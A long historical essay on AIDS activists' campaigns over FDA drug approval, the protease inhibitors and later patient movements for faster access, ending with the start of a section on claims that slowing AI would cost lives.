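TAG's members had fought for early access, and the drug ddC did the most to change their minds about it. Harrington represented people with AIDS on the FDA's advisory panel for ddC in April 1992. Activists debated the drug at length the night before. In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*, Harrington (2001) recalls that he saw no evidence that ddC was safe or effective, but voted to approve it for use with AZT because most activists wanted it and patients had so little else.

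The manufacturer, Hoffmann-La Roche, promised to run further studies once ddC was on sale, but according to TAG it never did. In 1993 a government-funded trial found that patients who had already taken AZT did no better overall on AZT plus ddC than on AZT alone. The combination was also about 50 percent more toxic.

The next drug, d4T, came before the panel in May 1994, and Gonsalves declined to support it. The evidence was so thin that the panel's chair, Deborah Cotton, asked David Feigal, the head of the FDA's antiviral division, whether evidence was required. Feigal said no. Cotton then asked whether evidence was allowed. The FDA approved d4T the following month.

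In the 1996 essay *Access versus Answers*, Harrington argued that these failures were part of a pattern. A company already selling a drug has little reason to pay for a trial that may show it does not work. The FDA could threaten to withdraw the drug, but Harrington thought it would do so only if the side effects were "truly ghoulish". Ellen Cooper had given much the same warning in 1987, while she was at the FDA. In July 1994 she joined TAG's members at a meeting to prepare for their talks with the FDA.

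An unproven drug also makes later drugs harder to judge, because once doctors treat it as standard, researchers feel obliged to compare new drugs with it. If nobody knows whether ddC is better than nothing, a trial in which a new drug does as well as ddC provides little evidence that the new drug works.

Most of the trials were also too small. Staley, writing in POZ, complained that researchers designed them to detect "home runs", drugs that would cut illness by half, when the existing drugs were at best "singles or doubles". A standard formula shows how much this matters. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug's effect, a trial with two equal groups must continue until about

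42 ÷ (ln r)²

participants have fallen ill or died. Here r is the rate of illness on the new drug divided by the rate on the old one. Roche planned one of its trials to detect a cut of 52 percent, which takes about 80 cases. But ddI had reduced illness by only about 15 percent in similar patients, and detecting that takes about 1,600.

The formula also explains Harrington's claim about ddI. He argued that if many more of the people who took the drug through early access, without any control group, had entered the trial that eventually proved its value, researchers would have had the answer in six months instead of three years, and parallel track would have been unnecessary. A trial needs a certain number of illnesses and deaths to produce an answer, and one with six times as many patients reaches that number about six times as fast.

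Harrington was right that this was a waste of information, but six months was optimistic. Many people took ddI because they could not tolerate AZT, so they could not have joined a trial that might assign them to it. A short trial also measures only short-term effects, however many people join. A very large six-month trial of early AZT would probably have shown a benefit, but Concorde showed that the benefit did not last.

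Early access could sometimes produce evidence about a drug. Bristol-Myers gave half the people in its d4T program a higher dose and half a lower one, and learned that the lower dose was safer.

TAG also questioned who had benefited from the campaign for access. Staley called himself a typical "self-empowered" patient, a gay white man with a specialist doctor and a subscription to every treatment newsletter. Such patients could get the latest drug and make an informed guess about it. He wrote that patients in the Medicaid clinics of New York, Newark and Miami took AZT until they could not tolerate it or died, because most doctors would not bother with unproven drugs unless a patient pressed them. On this view, good evidence about a drug helped poorer patients get it.

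### The fight over saquinavir

Protease inhibitors were a new class of drug. They block a different enzyme, protease, which HIV needs to make copies that can infect new cells. Roche's saquinavir was the first to reach patients.

Harrington had doubted the plans for the drug since 1992, when he sat on the committee that reviewed a government-funded trial of it. Roche had not found the highest dose patients could tolerate, although little of the drug seemed to reach the blood. The statistical reviewer warned that the trial could not detect a moderate effect. When Harrington raised these points, two senior researchers went into the hallway with Roche's representative to look at the company's figures, then returned and said the dose was fine.

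The trial compared AZT plus ddC, AZT plus saquinavir, and all three drugs together in 302 patients over 24 weeks. In May 1994 the researchers reported that CD4 counts had risen by at least 25 cells or 25 percent in 63 percent of patients on three drugs, 53 percent on AZT plus saquinavir, and 33 percent on AZT plus ddC. Only two patients had died, too few to compare survival among the groups. Roche prepared to ask for accelerated approval.

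On June 16, TAG and three other AIDS organizations asked FDA commissioner David Kessler not to invite the application yet. Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) gives their reasons. Too few people had taken saquinavir, and for too short a time, to judge its safety, Roche's planned follow-up trials were too weak, and nobody knew what a change in CD4 counts meant for a drug of this kind. The groups also feared that every later protease inhibitor would be approved on equally thin evidence.

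TAG proposed a "large, simple trial" instead. Anyone with a CD4 count under 500 could join and keep taking whichever older drugs they chose, and researchers would add either saquinavir or a placebo at random. People whose treatments had all failed, or whose counts were below 50, would get saquinavir outside the trial. TAG first estimated that the trial would need 18,000 participants, and Time reported that it would last two to five years. Six years earlier, many of the same activists had demanded an end to placebo trials, though they had objected to giving patients only a placebo. Spencer Cox of TAG told the magazine, "We were naive," and added that standards existed for a reason.

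Roche faxed the letter to activist groups across the country. *Protease Inhibited* (Horn, 1996) reports that more than 50 organizations united to defend accelerated approval. An anonymous leaflet called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite". "There's a space in my medicine cabinet," said Jeff Getty of ACT UP's San Francisco chapter, who had expected a protease inhibitor to fill it by November.

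Martin Delaney of Project Inform led the opposition. He wanted the FDA to approve protease inhibitors as quickly as possible, even if nobody would know for sure how effective they were. He agreed that researchers should collect better data, but called it "unfortunate" that the FDA was discussing this together with fast approval (*Debate Renewed Over Fast Approval for AIDS Drugs*, Los Angeles Times, 1994). A Los Angeles doctor said at the same FDA hearing that patients were being "protected to death". According to BioWorld, others warned that a higher standard would discourage companies from developing AIDS drugs at all.

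TAG replied that it wanted to add information without taking access away. That was hard to reconcile with its letter, in which it had proposed the trial "instead of" accelerated approval for the time being. By September TAG had clarified that it would support accelerated approval based on laboratory measures if the company was already running a trial likely to show whether the drug prolonged health or life, and had supplied the drug to patients who could not join. ACT UP's treatment committee in New York signed a joint statement with TAG complaining that the FDA had no way to make companies finish their studies, so activists were not divided strictly by organization.

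The dispute was partly between patients in different positions. Someone with a CD4 count of 30 might die before any large trial ended, and could reasonably take a weak drug over none. Someone with a count of 400 had years in which to benefit from knowing what worked, and more to lose from a bad first treatment. TAG's plan allowed for this difference by giving the sickest patients saquinavir without a placebo group. But the trial would have needed enough saquinavir for at least 9,000 people, and a year later Roche was still rationing the drug by lottery.

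The letter may not have affected the timing. Staley wrote that FDA officials told TAG they had already warned Roche it was too early to apply, though Harrington later said that saquinavir's delay was "thanks in part to our intervention". TAG has a better claim to have improved the trials, since Roche enlarged its main trial from about 1,500 patients to more than 3,000, partly in response to the criticism. The rival groups had also reconciled by then, and POZ's *Kissy Kissy* describes a joint petition by TAG, ACT UP and Project Inform for early access to saquinavir.

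Roche opened a program in 1995, a few months before approval, and chose patients by lottery. Because the selection was random, comparing the winners with the losers would have shown whether the drug helped people survive, but Roche did not collect the data.

### Three approvals in four months

The FDA approved all three of the first protease inhibitors between December 1995 and March 1996.

| Drug | Approved | Review time | Main evidence at approval |
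|---|---|---|---|
| Saquinavir (Roche) | December 7, 1995 | 97 days | CD4 counts in more than 900 patients |
| Ritonavir (Abbott) | March 1, 1996 | 72 days | Deaths and illness in 1,090 patients with advanced disease |
| Indinavir (Merck) | March 13, 1996 | 42 days | CD4 counts and virus levels in 586 patients |

TAG supported saquinavir's approval because Roche had largely met its conditions. In the trials the FDA (1995) described, combinations that included saquinavir raised CD4 counts by an average of 30 to 40 cells over 16 weeks. The advisory panel was stricter than TAG on one point and refused to recommend the drug for use on its own.

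Patients disagreed about whether to take the new drug. Horn describes two New Yorkers who had both run out of other options. Steve Visscher got saquinavir through Roche's program in August 1995, and within months the virus had almost disappeared from his blood. Michael Brigette, who had only 34 CD4 cells, got a prescription on the day the drug was approved but did not fill it. He feared the virus would become resistant to saquinavir and then to the better drugs that were coming.

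Ritonavir's trial was close to what TAG had wanted, and Harrington says TAG designed it. Cameron, Heath-Chiozzi and colleagues (1998) gave ritonavir or a placebo to patients with CD4 counts of 100 or less, who could also take up to two of the older drugs. Ritonavir cut deaths by 43 percent over about six months, according to The Pharma Letter's *Ritonavir Cuts HIV Deaths by Almost Half, Says Study*. The researchers then offered it to everyone in the trial. After a median of 51 weeks, 16 percent of those who started on ritonavir had died, compared with 23 percent of those who started on the placebo.

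Because of this evidence, ritonavir received full approval for advanced disease, which neither of its rivals had. Abbott had shown that its drug saved lives and still reached the market before Merck, which had relied on laboratory measures. A trial of 1,090 patients was enough to show that benefit because the drug was powerful and the patients were very ill. TAG had planned for 18,000 patients because it expected a weaker drug and wanted to know whether it helped healthier people too.

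The FDA approved indinavir based on two controlled trials and a smaller study (FDA, 1996). The following year, *A controlled trial of two nucleoside analogues plus indinavir* (Hammer, Squires and colleagues, 1997) proved that the drug prolonged health and life. Roche announced in May 1996 that even saquinavir, the weakest of the three drugs, prolonged survival when combined with an older drug. For all three drugs, then, the laboratory measures had correctly indicated that patients would benefit.

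### Faster rules or better drugs

American death certificates listed HIV as the cause of about 43,000 deaths in 1995, 31,000 in 1996 and 16,500 in 1997. Deaths had never fallen like this before in the epidemic. Doctors were now combining a protease inhibitor with two older drugs, and in many patients the virus fell to undetectable levels.

The faster rules could not have reduced deaths without better drugs. The FDA approved ddI, ddC and d4T quickly between 1991 and 1994, but deaths from HIV still rose every year until 1995. Part of that rise came from people infected in the 1980s who were only then falling ill, so the older drugs may have slowed the rise, but they did not reverse it.

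Once a good drug existed, speed saved many lives. If the whole decline had come a year later, with deaths staying at 43,000 in 1996 and falling to 31,000 in 1997, another 26,500 people would have died in those two years, or about 2,200 for each month of delay. This is a high estimate, because it includes any part of the decline due to better use of older drugs and better prevention of infections rather than to the new drugs.

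The number of months the activists' reforms saved is harder to estimate. The FDA's target for AIDS drugs was 180 days, so reviewing ritonavir in 72 days saved about three and a half months, or at most 8,000 lives at that rate. The true figure is probably much lower, because neither Abbott nor Merck could supply everyone at first. Accelerated approval brought indinavir to patients perhaps a year before its trial would have justified full approval. But very ill patients could have taken ritonavir in the meantime, since it had met the older standard. Accelerated approval therefore mattered most to people who were less ill and to those who could not tolerate ritonavir. In ritonavir's trial, 17 percent of patients stopped taking it because of side effects.

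The larger time saving came before companies applied for approval. Merck began testing indinavir in February 1993 and was selling it 37 months later. In the 1980s, testing and review had typically taken six to eight years. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, a history of American AIDS policy, credits activists with speeding up approval by two or more years. Activism doesn't account for all of that saving in the case of the protease inhibitors, which were strong enough to show their effects within weeks. It seems fair to say that the drugs caused the fall in deaths and that the reforms helped it happen in 1996 rather than a year or two later.

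Saquinavir illustrates the harm that haste could do. The body absorbed only about 4 percent of each dose, and low levels of a drug let the virus evolve resistance. By September 1995 a Stanford study of 40 patients had shown that higher doses worked better, but Roche sought approval for the lower dose. John James of *AIDS Treatment News* defended the decision, because the drug was hard to make and a higher dose would have delayed the trials and raised the price. Others thought Roche mainly wanted to be first.

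Brigette's fear turned out to be reasonable. In a later trial, researchers switched some patients who had taken saquinavir for about two years to indinavir. After eight weeks their virus levels had fallen by about 74 percent on average, whereas falls of 99 percent were common in people taking indinavir as their first protease inhibitor. The trial was small, and years of AZT had probably caused resistance to the older drugs as well. But if the FDA had approved saquinavir in mid-1994, thousands more people might have lost much of the benefit of the drugs that arrived in 1996. Early release could do harm even when a drug was safe and worked a little, and a simple count of lives saved and lost during the wait leaves out that harm.

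Doctors also still did not know when to start treatment. Shortly before ritonavir's approval, Abbott executives told activists that they had no data on patients with CD4 counts above 250, and that such patients should "wait for the data". According to Treatment Action Group's *The Race to Ritonavir*, one executive estimated that an answer would take 20,000 patient-years of follow-up, the equivalent of following 20,000 people for a year. That was about the size of the trial that had made TAG so unpopular in 1994, and Abbott had no plans to run one like it.

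## Patient movements that followed the AIDS model, 1997 to 2026

By 1996 AIDS activists had won faster access to drugs, and many of them had concluded that patients also needed better evidence. Patients with other diseases mostly copied the campaign for access. Some wanted a general right to take drugs the FDA had not approved. Others wanted the agency to approve a particular drug, and they were more successful.

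| Campaign | Demand | Evidence at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abigail Alliance, 2001–2008 | Sale of drugs to dying patients after Phase 1 | Small safety studies | Lost in court |
| Right to Try, 2014–2018 | Use of drugs after Phase 1 without the FDA's permission | Small safety studies | Federal law in 2018; 21 drugs supplied by the end of 2024 |
| Eteplirsen, 2016 | Approval for muscular dystrophy | A 12-patient study | Accelerated approval |
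| Aducanumab, 2021 | Approval for Alzheimer's disease | Two trials with conflicting results | Accelerated approval; maker dropped it in 2024 |
| Relyvrio, 2022 | Approval for ALS | One trial of 137 patients | Full approval; maker withdrew it in 2024 after a larger trial failed |

### A right to unapproved drugs

Abigail Burroughs, a college student with head and neck cancer, died in 2001. She had been unable to get Erbitux, an experimental drug then available only in colon cancer trials. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs. In 2003 it asked the FDA to let companies sell drugs that had passed Phase 1 to terminally ill patients with no other options. ACT UP had made much the same demand in 1988. The FDA replied that the proposal gave "almost total weight" to early availability and little to knowing whether a drug helped or harmed.

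The Alliance sued, arguing that long trials and restricted access amounted to "a death sentence" and that the Constitution protected a dying patient's right to try an experimental drug. It also challenged the rule against profiting from unapproved drugs, which it blamed for companies' reluctance to supply them. A majority of a three-judge appeals court panel agreed with the Alliance in May 2006, but the full court reversed that decision in August 2007 by eight votes to two.

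In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. Eschenbach* (2007), the D.C. Circuit majority said that a right to experimental drugs would have to be "deeply rooted" in American history. The Alliance pointed out that the government had left judgments about effectiveness to doctors until 1962. The majority answered that Phases 2 and 3 also test safety, and that American governments had regulated dangerous drugs since Virginia passed a law in 1736. According to SCOTUSblog, the two dissenters thought the real issue was "a right to save one's life". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2008.

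The Alliance made the AIDS activists' arguments but lacked their leverage. Officials and researchers had needed people with AIDS to join trials and follow the rules, but judges needed nothing from the Alliance. The National Organization for Rare Disorders, a federation of patient groups, also opposed the Alliance and filed a brief supporting the FDA. One of the organization's lawyers was William Schultz, who in 1989 had proposed judging any version of parallel track by whether it would have released laetrile.

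The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian research group in Arizona, then took the idea to legislatures. It claims credit for 41 state laws, and President Trump signed the federal Right to Try Act in May 2018. Under the federal law, a patient does not need the FDA's permission to take a drug that has passed Phase 1 if a doctor and the drug's manufacturer agree. The patient must have a life-threatening disease, have run out of approved treatments, and be unable to join a trial.

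Few people seem to have used the Right to Try law. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs supplied under it from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. The agency does not publish the number of patients. In 2026 Trump repeated a claim that the law had saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence when asked, according to *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026). The law has not improved knowledge of the drugs. Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* explains that the law limits the FDA's use of these patients' results. The agency did not use them in reviewing any of the 21 drugs.

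The law bypassed an agency that was already approving nearly every request. From 2019 to 2023 the FDA approved 17,806 of 17,964 individual-patient requests for expanded access. It refused about 32 a year, so removing its veto could not have helped many people, unless the paperwork was discouraging doctors from applying. The current form takes about 45 minutes to complete.

Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies refuse such requests far more often than the agency does, and Right to Try does not require them to agree. The chief executive of BrainStorm, which was developing a stem cell treatment for ALS, promised patients access once the law passed, but the company then supplied only one activist, according to Scientific American's *Fed Up with Washington, ALS Advocates Consider ACT UP’s Take-No-Prisoners Approach*. Large companies have another reason to avoid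 the law, because they hope the FDA will approve their drugs and gain nothing by bypassing the agency.

Jeffrey Singer, who supported the law, concedes in the Cato Institute's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can’t They Use It?* that its record is "far thinner than the rhetoric". He and Alison Bateman-House, a bioethicist who is critical of the law, both think it helped indirectly, because the publicity taught patients and doctors that expanded access existed. Requests for individual patients rose from about 1,200 a year in 2010–15 to about 3,600 a year in 2019–23.

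### Approvals against expert advice

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that mostly affects boys. Their bodies cannot make enough dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and most die between their early twenties and their forties. In 2016 the FDA had not yet approved a drug for it. Sarepta, a small company, had tested its drug eteplirsen in 12 boys and compared them with the records of earlier patients, according to Xconomy's *After New Data, FDA Bucks Advisory Panel, Approves Sarepta’s Duchenne Drug*. Thirty years earlier, Mathilde Krim had wanted researchers to test AZT the same way.

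Dozens of boys in wheelchairs came to the advisory panel's meeting in April 2016, where 52 members of the public spoke. BioSpace's *How HIV/AIDS Activism Led to Broader Patient Activism in Clinical Trials* adds that 109 members of Congress and 36 Duchenne specialists had written to the FDA. William Dunn, whose division was reviewing the drug, told the meeting that anecdotes and emotion did not change the data, according to RAPS (2016), a news service for regulatory specialists. The panel voted against the drug. The testimony did not persuade the agency's reviewers either, according to internal memos described in Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*.

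Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug center, overruled them. In September she granted accelerated approval because eteplirsen had raised dystrophin, though only from an average of 0.16 percent of normal to 0.44 percent. Ellis Unger, a senior official, appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf. In an email quoted by RAPS, Unger wrote that this might be the first time a center director had overruled both the reviewers and the advisers on whether a drug worked. Fortune (2016) reported that he also warned that regulators might have to give in to publicity campaigns in future. Califf let Woodcock's decision stand.

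The families probably influenced Woodcock, who had met patient groups between six and twelve times early in the review, according to BioPharma Dive. She also had other reasons, including concern that a rejection could ruin Sarepta, which was working on other Duchenne drugs. Sachs, Price and Zettler (2024), in *Rethinking Innovation at FDA*, observe that the agency has publicly defended several disputed approvals partly as a way to support innovation. ACT UP's negotiators had won over some of the scientists who first opposed them, but the Duchenne families did not need to win over the scientists in their case because Woodcock, the scientists' superior, agreed with the families.

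Patients and families who wanted the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab had a much larger organization behind them, the Alzheimer's Association. Biogen had stopped two trials of the drug, with about 3,200 volunteers in all, because they seemed to be failing, but later argued from the same data that one of them had shown a slower decline. Ten of the eleven members of the FDA's panel voted against the drug. The Association lobbied hard for it, and in June 2021 the FDA approved it because it reduced amyloid, a substance that builds up in patients' brains, though scientists had long disputed whether amyloid causes the disease. Three panel members resigned, according to Nautilus' *How the Drug Industry Has Exploited Reforms*, and a congressional inquiry later found that the agency had worked too closely with Biogen.

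Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. The campaign had persuaded the FDA, but Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, made its own judgment of the evidence and refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. Few patients took it, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

### The ALS campaigns

ALS destroys the nerves that control the muscles and usually kills within two to five years. In June 2019 a group of ALS patients who had met mostly through Facebook planned a protest outside the FDA, using ACT UP as their model. They wanted three treatments made available within six months. BrainStorm's was in a Phase 3 trial, another had finished only Phase 1, and researchers had tried the third on just three people. "They've been proven," said Mike Henson, one of the organizers. BrainStorm's treatment failed its trial the following year.

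ALS groups had more success with Relyvrio, a drug from a small company, Amylyx. In a 24-week trial of 137 people, those who took the drug lost physical function about a quarter more slowly than those on placebo. The ice bucket challenge, a viral fundraising campaign in 2014, had helped pay for the trial. In March 2022 the FDA's panel voted six to four that the evidence was not enough. The agency took the unusual step of calling the panel back in September, and one of Amylyx's chief executives promised to withdraw the drug if a larger trial failed. The panel then voted seven to two in favor, and the FDA approved the drug that month.

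The larger trial, with 664 people, found no benefit. Amylyx announced the result in March 2024 and took Relyvrio off the market in April.

If the FDA was going to take the risk on Relyvrio, this was a fairly good way to do it. The larger trial was already under way, so the mistake lasted about 18 months, and the drug seems to have done patients little physical harm. But insurers and patients had paid for an ineffective drug with a list price of about $158,000 a year. The FDA had also given it full approval with no legal conditions, so the quick withdrawal depended on the company keeping its word.

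### How often later trials confirm the benefit

Most drugs that have received accelerated approval on a surrogate endpoint treat cancer. In a 2024 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 63 percent to regular approval, and companies had withdrawn 22 percent. The rest were still pending.

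Only 43 percent had been shown in a confirmatory trial to help patients live longer or better. That figure is lower than 63 percent because the FDA often accepted another surrogate, such as the time before a tumor grew, as confirmation. The remaining drugs may still help people, since a trial can miss a real benefit, but after five years patients still could not know whether they would.

The first three protease inhibitors for HIV had a better record, because trials soon confirmed that they all prolonged life. They were powerful drugs that acted directly on the virus known to cause the disease, while aducanumab was neither powerful nor aimed at a known cause of Alzheimer's.

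Another problem was that the FDA gave Biogen until 2030, nine years after approval, to finish its confirmatory trial of aducanumab. Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA may now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, companies must report on progress every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. Mark Harrington had complained in the 1990s that companies had little reason to finish confirmatory trials once they were selling the drug. The new law addresses part of that complaint, but officials must still be willing to withdraw a drug that patients want.

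### New exceptions since 2025

An episode in July 2025 suggests how hard that can be. Sarepta had won approval for Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne, and two teenage boys who received it died of liver failure. The FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Families, patient groups and some of the president's political allies objected. Ten days later the agency said that boys who could still walk should be able to get the treatment again. Both boys who died could no longer walk, so the FDA had a medical reason as well as a political one for making that distinction.

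The agency has also made it easier to approve drugs for very rare diseases. In September 2025 it announced that one trial without a control group, backed by other evidence, could be enough for approval in some genetic diseases with fewer than about 1,000 American patients. In November its leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments tailored to a single patient's mutation, after doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug made only for him. Conventional trials are often impossible for diseases this rare, so the case for an exception is much stronger than it was for Alzheimer's, which affects millions of people.

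In 2025, Montana loosened its rules to let licensed clinics sell treatments that have passed only Phase 1 trials, including to people who are not dying. The law's supporters included people who hope for drugs that slow aging. As with Right to Try, companies have to be willing to supply the drugs.

### Do organized patients get faster approvals?

A list of remembered campaigns cannot show how much organizing helps, because it leaves out the ones that attracted little attention. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who attributes the FDA's caution to concern for its reputation, looked for a general pattern in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002). He studied 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000.

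Carpenter treats approval as a decision about when to stop waiting. In a much simplified version of the model, the FDA continues to review a drug as long as

q × D > c.

Here q is the chance that another month of review will reveal a reason to refuse the drug, D is the damage to the agency's reputation if it approves such a drug, and c is the blame it receives for a month's delay. As the review goes on, q falls until waiting is no longer worth the blame. Organized patients and journalists raise c. If they double it, the agency stops its review when q is twice as high as it would otherwise have been. Pressure therefore makes approval faster and mistakes more likely.

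Carpenter measured the strength of patient groups using a national directory that listed their budgets and members. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) describes the same approach, along with counts of stories about each disease in the *Washington Post* and on television news. The 2002 study found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had wealthy patient groups and more press coverage. Having many small groups could weaken the effect, probably because they struggled to coordinate. Elected officials seemed to matter less than the press.

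In the Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), Carpenter compared asthma with arthritis. Asthma killed and hospitalized more Americans, but the FDA took longer to approve drugs for it. People with asthma tended to be younger and poorer. "The better organized and more newsworthy patients tend to get quicker results," Carpenter said. He also found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with longer hospital stays, so the agency was responding to severity as well as pressure.

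These results are correlations. A rich patient group may pay for research that leads to better drugs, and the FDA would approve those faster anyway. The theory also fits the history of AIDS less well than Carpenter and colleagues suggest. They argue that approving a first drug satisfies many patients and so reduces the pressure for more. Their main example is AIDS after the FDA approved AZT in 1987. But ACT UP was founded the month AZT was approved, and its largest protest at the FDA came a year and a half later. A first drug is likely to quiet patients only if it works well enough.

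Few other researchers have tested the question. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, found only 15 studies of what besides trial results affects the FDA's decisions, five of them led by Carpenter. Ten of the 15 mainly measured how quickly the FDA decided. One study of the decisions themselves covered 376 advisory panel votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that neither press coverage nor favorable speakers at the hearings made the FDA more likely to depart from its panel's advice. Eteplirsen and aducanumab, both approved after that period, look like exceptions.

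Slow review is also less of a problem than it was. The median review took 26.6 months before drug companies began paying user fees in 1992 and 9.9 months after 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. With shorter reviews, patient groups have had more reason to challenge the FDA's standard of evidence, but researchers have the least proof that pressure works on that standard.

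### Deadly diseases without a movement

The number of people a disease kills does not predict whether patients will form a movement. Lung cancer kills about 125,000 Americans a year, nearly three times as many as HIV killed in 1995, its worst year. The government estimates that sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, kills at least 350,000 American adults a year. Both diseases have charities and advocates, but neither has produced anything like ACT UP.

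Sepsis can kill within days, which leaves patients no time to organize, and few people know in advance that they will get it. Lung cancer patients are mostly old, and for decades most of them died within a year or so of diagnosis. Many people also blame them for smoking. Stigma alone does not explain their silence, since people with AIDS faced worse. People with lung cancer usually have nothing in common except the disease, so they lack existing networks like those that gay men could build on.

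Press coverage follows a similar pattern. The Canadian study *External influences and priority-setting for anti-cancer agents* counted 51 news reports about the breast cancer drug trastuzumab in the 76 days between its trial results and a province's decision to pay for it. Important new treatments for lung and prostate cancer got 17 reports each. Trastuzumab was an unusually good drug, which accounts for some of the attention, but breast cancer also had a large and experienced patient movement.

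The patients who did organize had time, or had relatives who could act for them. Parents of boys with Duchenne can campaign for ten or twenty years. People with ALS have less time, but many stay mentally clear as their bodies fail. In Alzheimer's disease, families and a large charity speak for the patients. The successful campaigns also asked for a specific drug that an official had the power to approve. People with sepsis or lung cancer have often had no such drug to ask for.

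People harmed by a drug may have no one to speak for them. A former FDA employee told ProPublica, in *FDA Repays Industry by Rushing Risky Drugs to Market*, that the people who never come to advisory meetings are "the people who died in the trial". Before 1962, visible victims of bad drugs had moved Congress while the victims of delay went unnoticed. At a modern hearing on a drug for a fatal disease, the patients harmed by delay are often the visible ones, and those harmed by the drug go unnoticed.

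### Who pays the patient groups

Carpenter and colleagues found no consistent evidence that a drug company's own political influence sped up approval of its drugs. If patients have influence that companies lack, a company has good reason to support them.

McCoy and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2017 that at least 83 percent of 104 large American patient organizations took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Biogen gave the Alzheimer's Association $275,000 in 2020, and its partner Eisai gave $250,000. Those gifts were tiny beside the association's income of several hundred million dollars a year, so they are weak evidence that the companies bought its support for their drug. Families desperate for a treatment may well have wanted it anyway.

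Money can still affect which patients are heard. A company will help a group that wants its product, but has little reason to help one that asks for a longer trial. A small group for a rare disease may also depend on a single company for both its budget and its only hope of a treatment.

### The wrong lesson from ACT UP

Gregg Gonsalves, who had declined to support d4T in 1994 as a member of TAG, later became an epidemiologist at Yale. He criticized the newer campaigns in a 2023 article in The Nation, *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*. He agrees that the FDA of the 1980s was too slow, but argues that later groups adopted the demand for "drugs into bodies" and forgot that people with AIDS were dying mainly because the drugs did not work well enough. AIDS activists had therefore also fought for more research and better trials.

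Gonsalves mainly argues that early approval weakens a company's incentive to finish its trials, because approval is the one reward the FDA can offer for finishing them. He mostly criticizes the Promising Pathways Act, a bill that would let companies sell drugs on less evidence than accelerated approval requires and take up to eight years to supply the rest. He prefers large parallel track programs, in which companies supply the drug free. He also regrets that ACT UP, by accusing the FDA of killing people, gave deregulators the emotional appeal they had lacked.

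Some large patient groups agree with him. The National Organization for Rare Disorders, which had also opposed the Abigail Alliance, opposed the bill because it would expose patients to "unsafe and ineffective medicines". The National Breast Cancer Coalition wants approvals based on whether patients live longer or better.

Patients on the other side argue from how little time they have. Henson said in 2019 that he did not know which was worse, getting ALS ten years earlier and "just knowing you're going to die", or getting it now and believing that a treatment existed. Someone in that position may reasonably accept a poor chance of benefit, and better evidence in eight years will come too late for them. Gonsalves replies that parallel track could give such a patient the drug without approval. That works only if the company can afford to give the drug away, and small companies often say they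 cannot.

A bioethics article, *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, argues more generally that delay kills. It cites a calculation by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat that the usual limit on wrongful approvals is much too strict for pancreatic cancer. A July 2026 follow-up, *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, dismisses Right to Try as far too narrow to solve the problem.

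The calculation supports the newer campaigns less than it seems to. Even at the more lenient standard, its working version required a trial with about 1,000 patients in each group. It supports judging the results of a large trial more generously when a disease is deadly, but not approving a drug after a study of 12 boys or selling one after Phase 1.

Safety data do not settle the dispute either. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from a technology policy institute, cites a study which found that drugs from one of the FDA's faster programs were as safe after approval as similar drugs outside it. But Carpenter and other colleagues found more safety problems in drugs that the FDA approved just before a review deadline. Neither finding addresses Gonsalves's main complaint, which is that patients are getting drugs that may not work.

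The two sides are closer on access than on approval. In 2019 four Republican senators who supported the ALS patients asked the FDA to bring back parallel track, and Gonsalves recommended the same four years later. In December 2021 Congress passed ACT for ALS, which ALS patients had lobbied hard for. It authorized up to $100 million a year, partly to pay for expanded access for people who could not join ALS trials and for research on how they fared. The law gave some patients experimental drugs without requiring the FDA to approve anything sooner.

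## The claim that slowing AI would cost lives, 2023 to 2026

The patients and families who campaigned for eteplirsen and Relyvrio wanted drugs that companies had already made. People who say that slowing AI would kill patients make ACT UP's argument that delay kills, but they are mostly talking about treatments that nobody has invented yet.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist and Netscape co-founder, published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on October 16, 2023. Most of its 5,221 words praise technology and free markets. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he wrote that medicine was "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. According to TechRadar, he also listed deaths that AI could prevent, from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire in war. He concluded that slowing AI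 at all would "cost lives", and that stopping AI that would have prevented a death was "a form of murder".

This accusation was harsher than Larry Kramer's charge of mass killing, which did not depend on intent. ACT UP could name the drugs it wanted the FDA to release, though most of them did not work. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and how Andreessen viewed the lives that AI might end.

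The first question was fair in 2023, when the best-known proposal was to pause training of the largest general-purpose models. Andreessen's worry became harder to dismiss in September 2026, when a leading developer proposed slowing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. By November, Newton (2026) was making a similar argument to doctors in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*.

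### Amodei's forecasts

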